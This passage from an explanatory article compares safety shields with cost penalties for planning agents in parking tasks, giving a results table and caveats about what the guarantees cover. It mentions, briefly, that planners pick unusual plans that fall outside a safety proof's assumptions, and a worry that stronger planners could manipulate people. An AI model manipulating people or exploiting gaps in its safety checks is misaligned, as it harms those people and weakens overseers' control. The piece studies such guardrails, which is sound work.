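4. If the next part of a plan fails this test, the vehicle falls back on the last stopping manoeuvre that passed.

Each row of the table covers 96 attempts with each planner.

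| Task | Parked, with penalty | Unsafe, with penalty | Parked, with shield | Unsafe, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

The planners also differed in how they predicted motion, so the shield doesn't explain the whole gap. In a cleaner test that switched off only the shield, the tractor and trailer's share of unsafe attempts rose from 0% to 34.4%, and the share parked fell from 82.3% to 60.4%. This is strong evidence that a guardrail works better as a calibrated constraint than as one more term in LeCun's sum.

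The results don't guarantee safety. With no violations in 288 attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%. The proof behind the 95% margin assumes that the chosen plan resembles the recorded ones, but Tian and colleagues show that planners select unusual plans. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the map of unsafe areas. The team needed thousands of simulated recordings labelled with positions and hazards, and such labels are much easier to produce for collisions than for human joy.

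These experiments involved a few physical hazards and mostly one task at a time. None tested LeCun's complete cost module, in which a learned configurator weights drives such as empathy, curiosity and self-protection against each other. None kept the cost fixed for months while the world model kept learning, or tracked the policies compiled from the model's plans. The planners chose among short movements, whereas Byrnes worries most about planners that can manipulate people or invent new technology. No one has tested a built-in cost on a planner of that kind.
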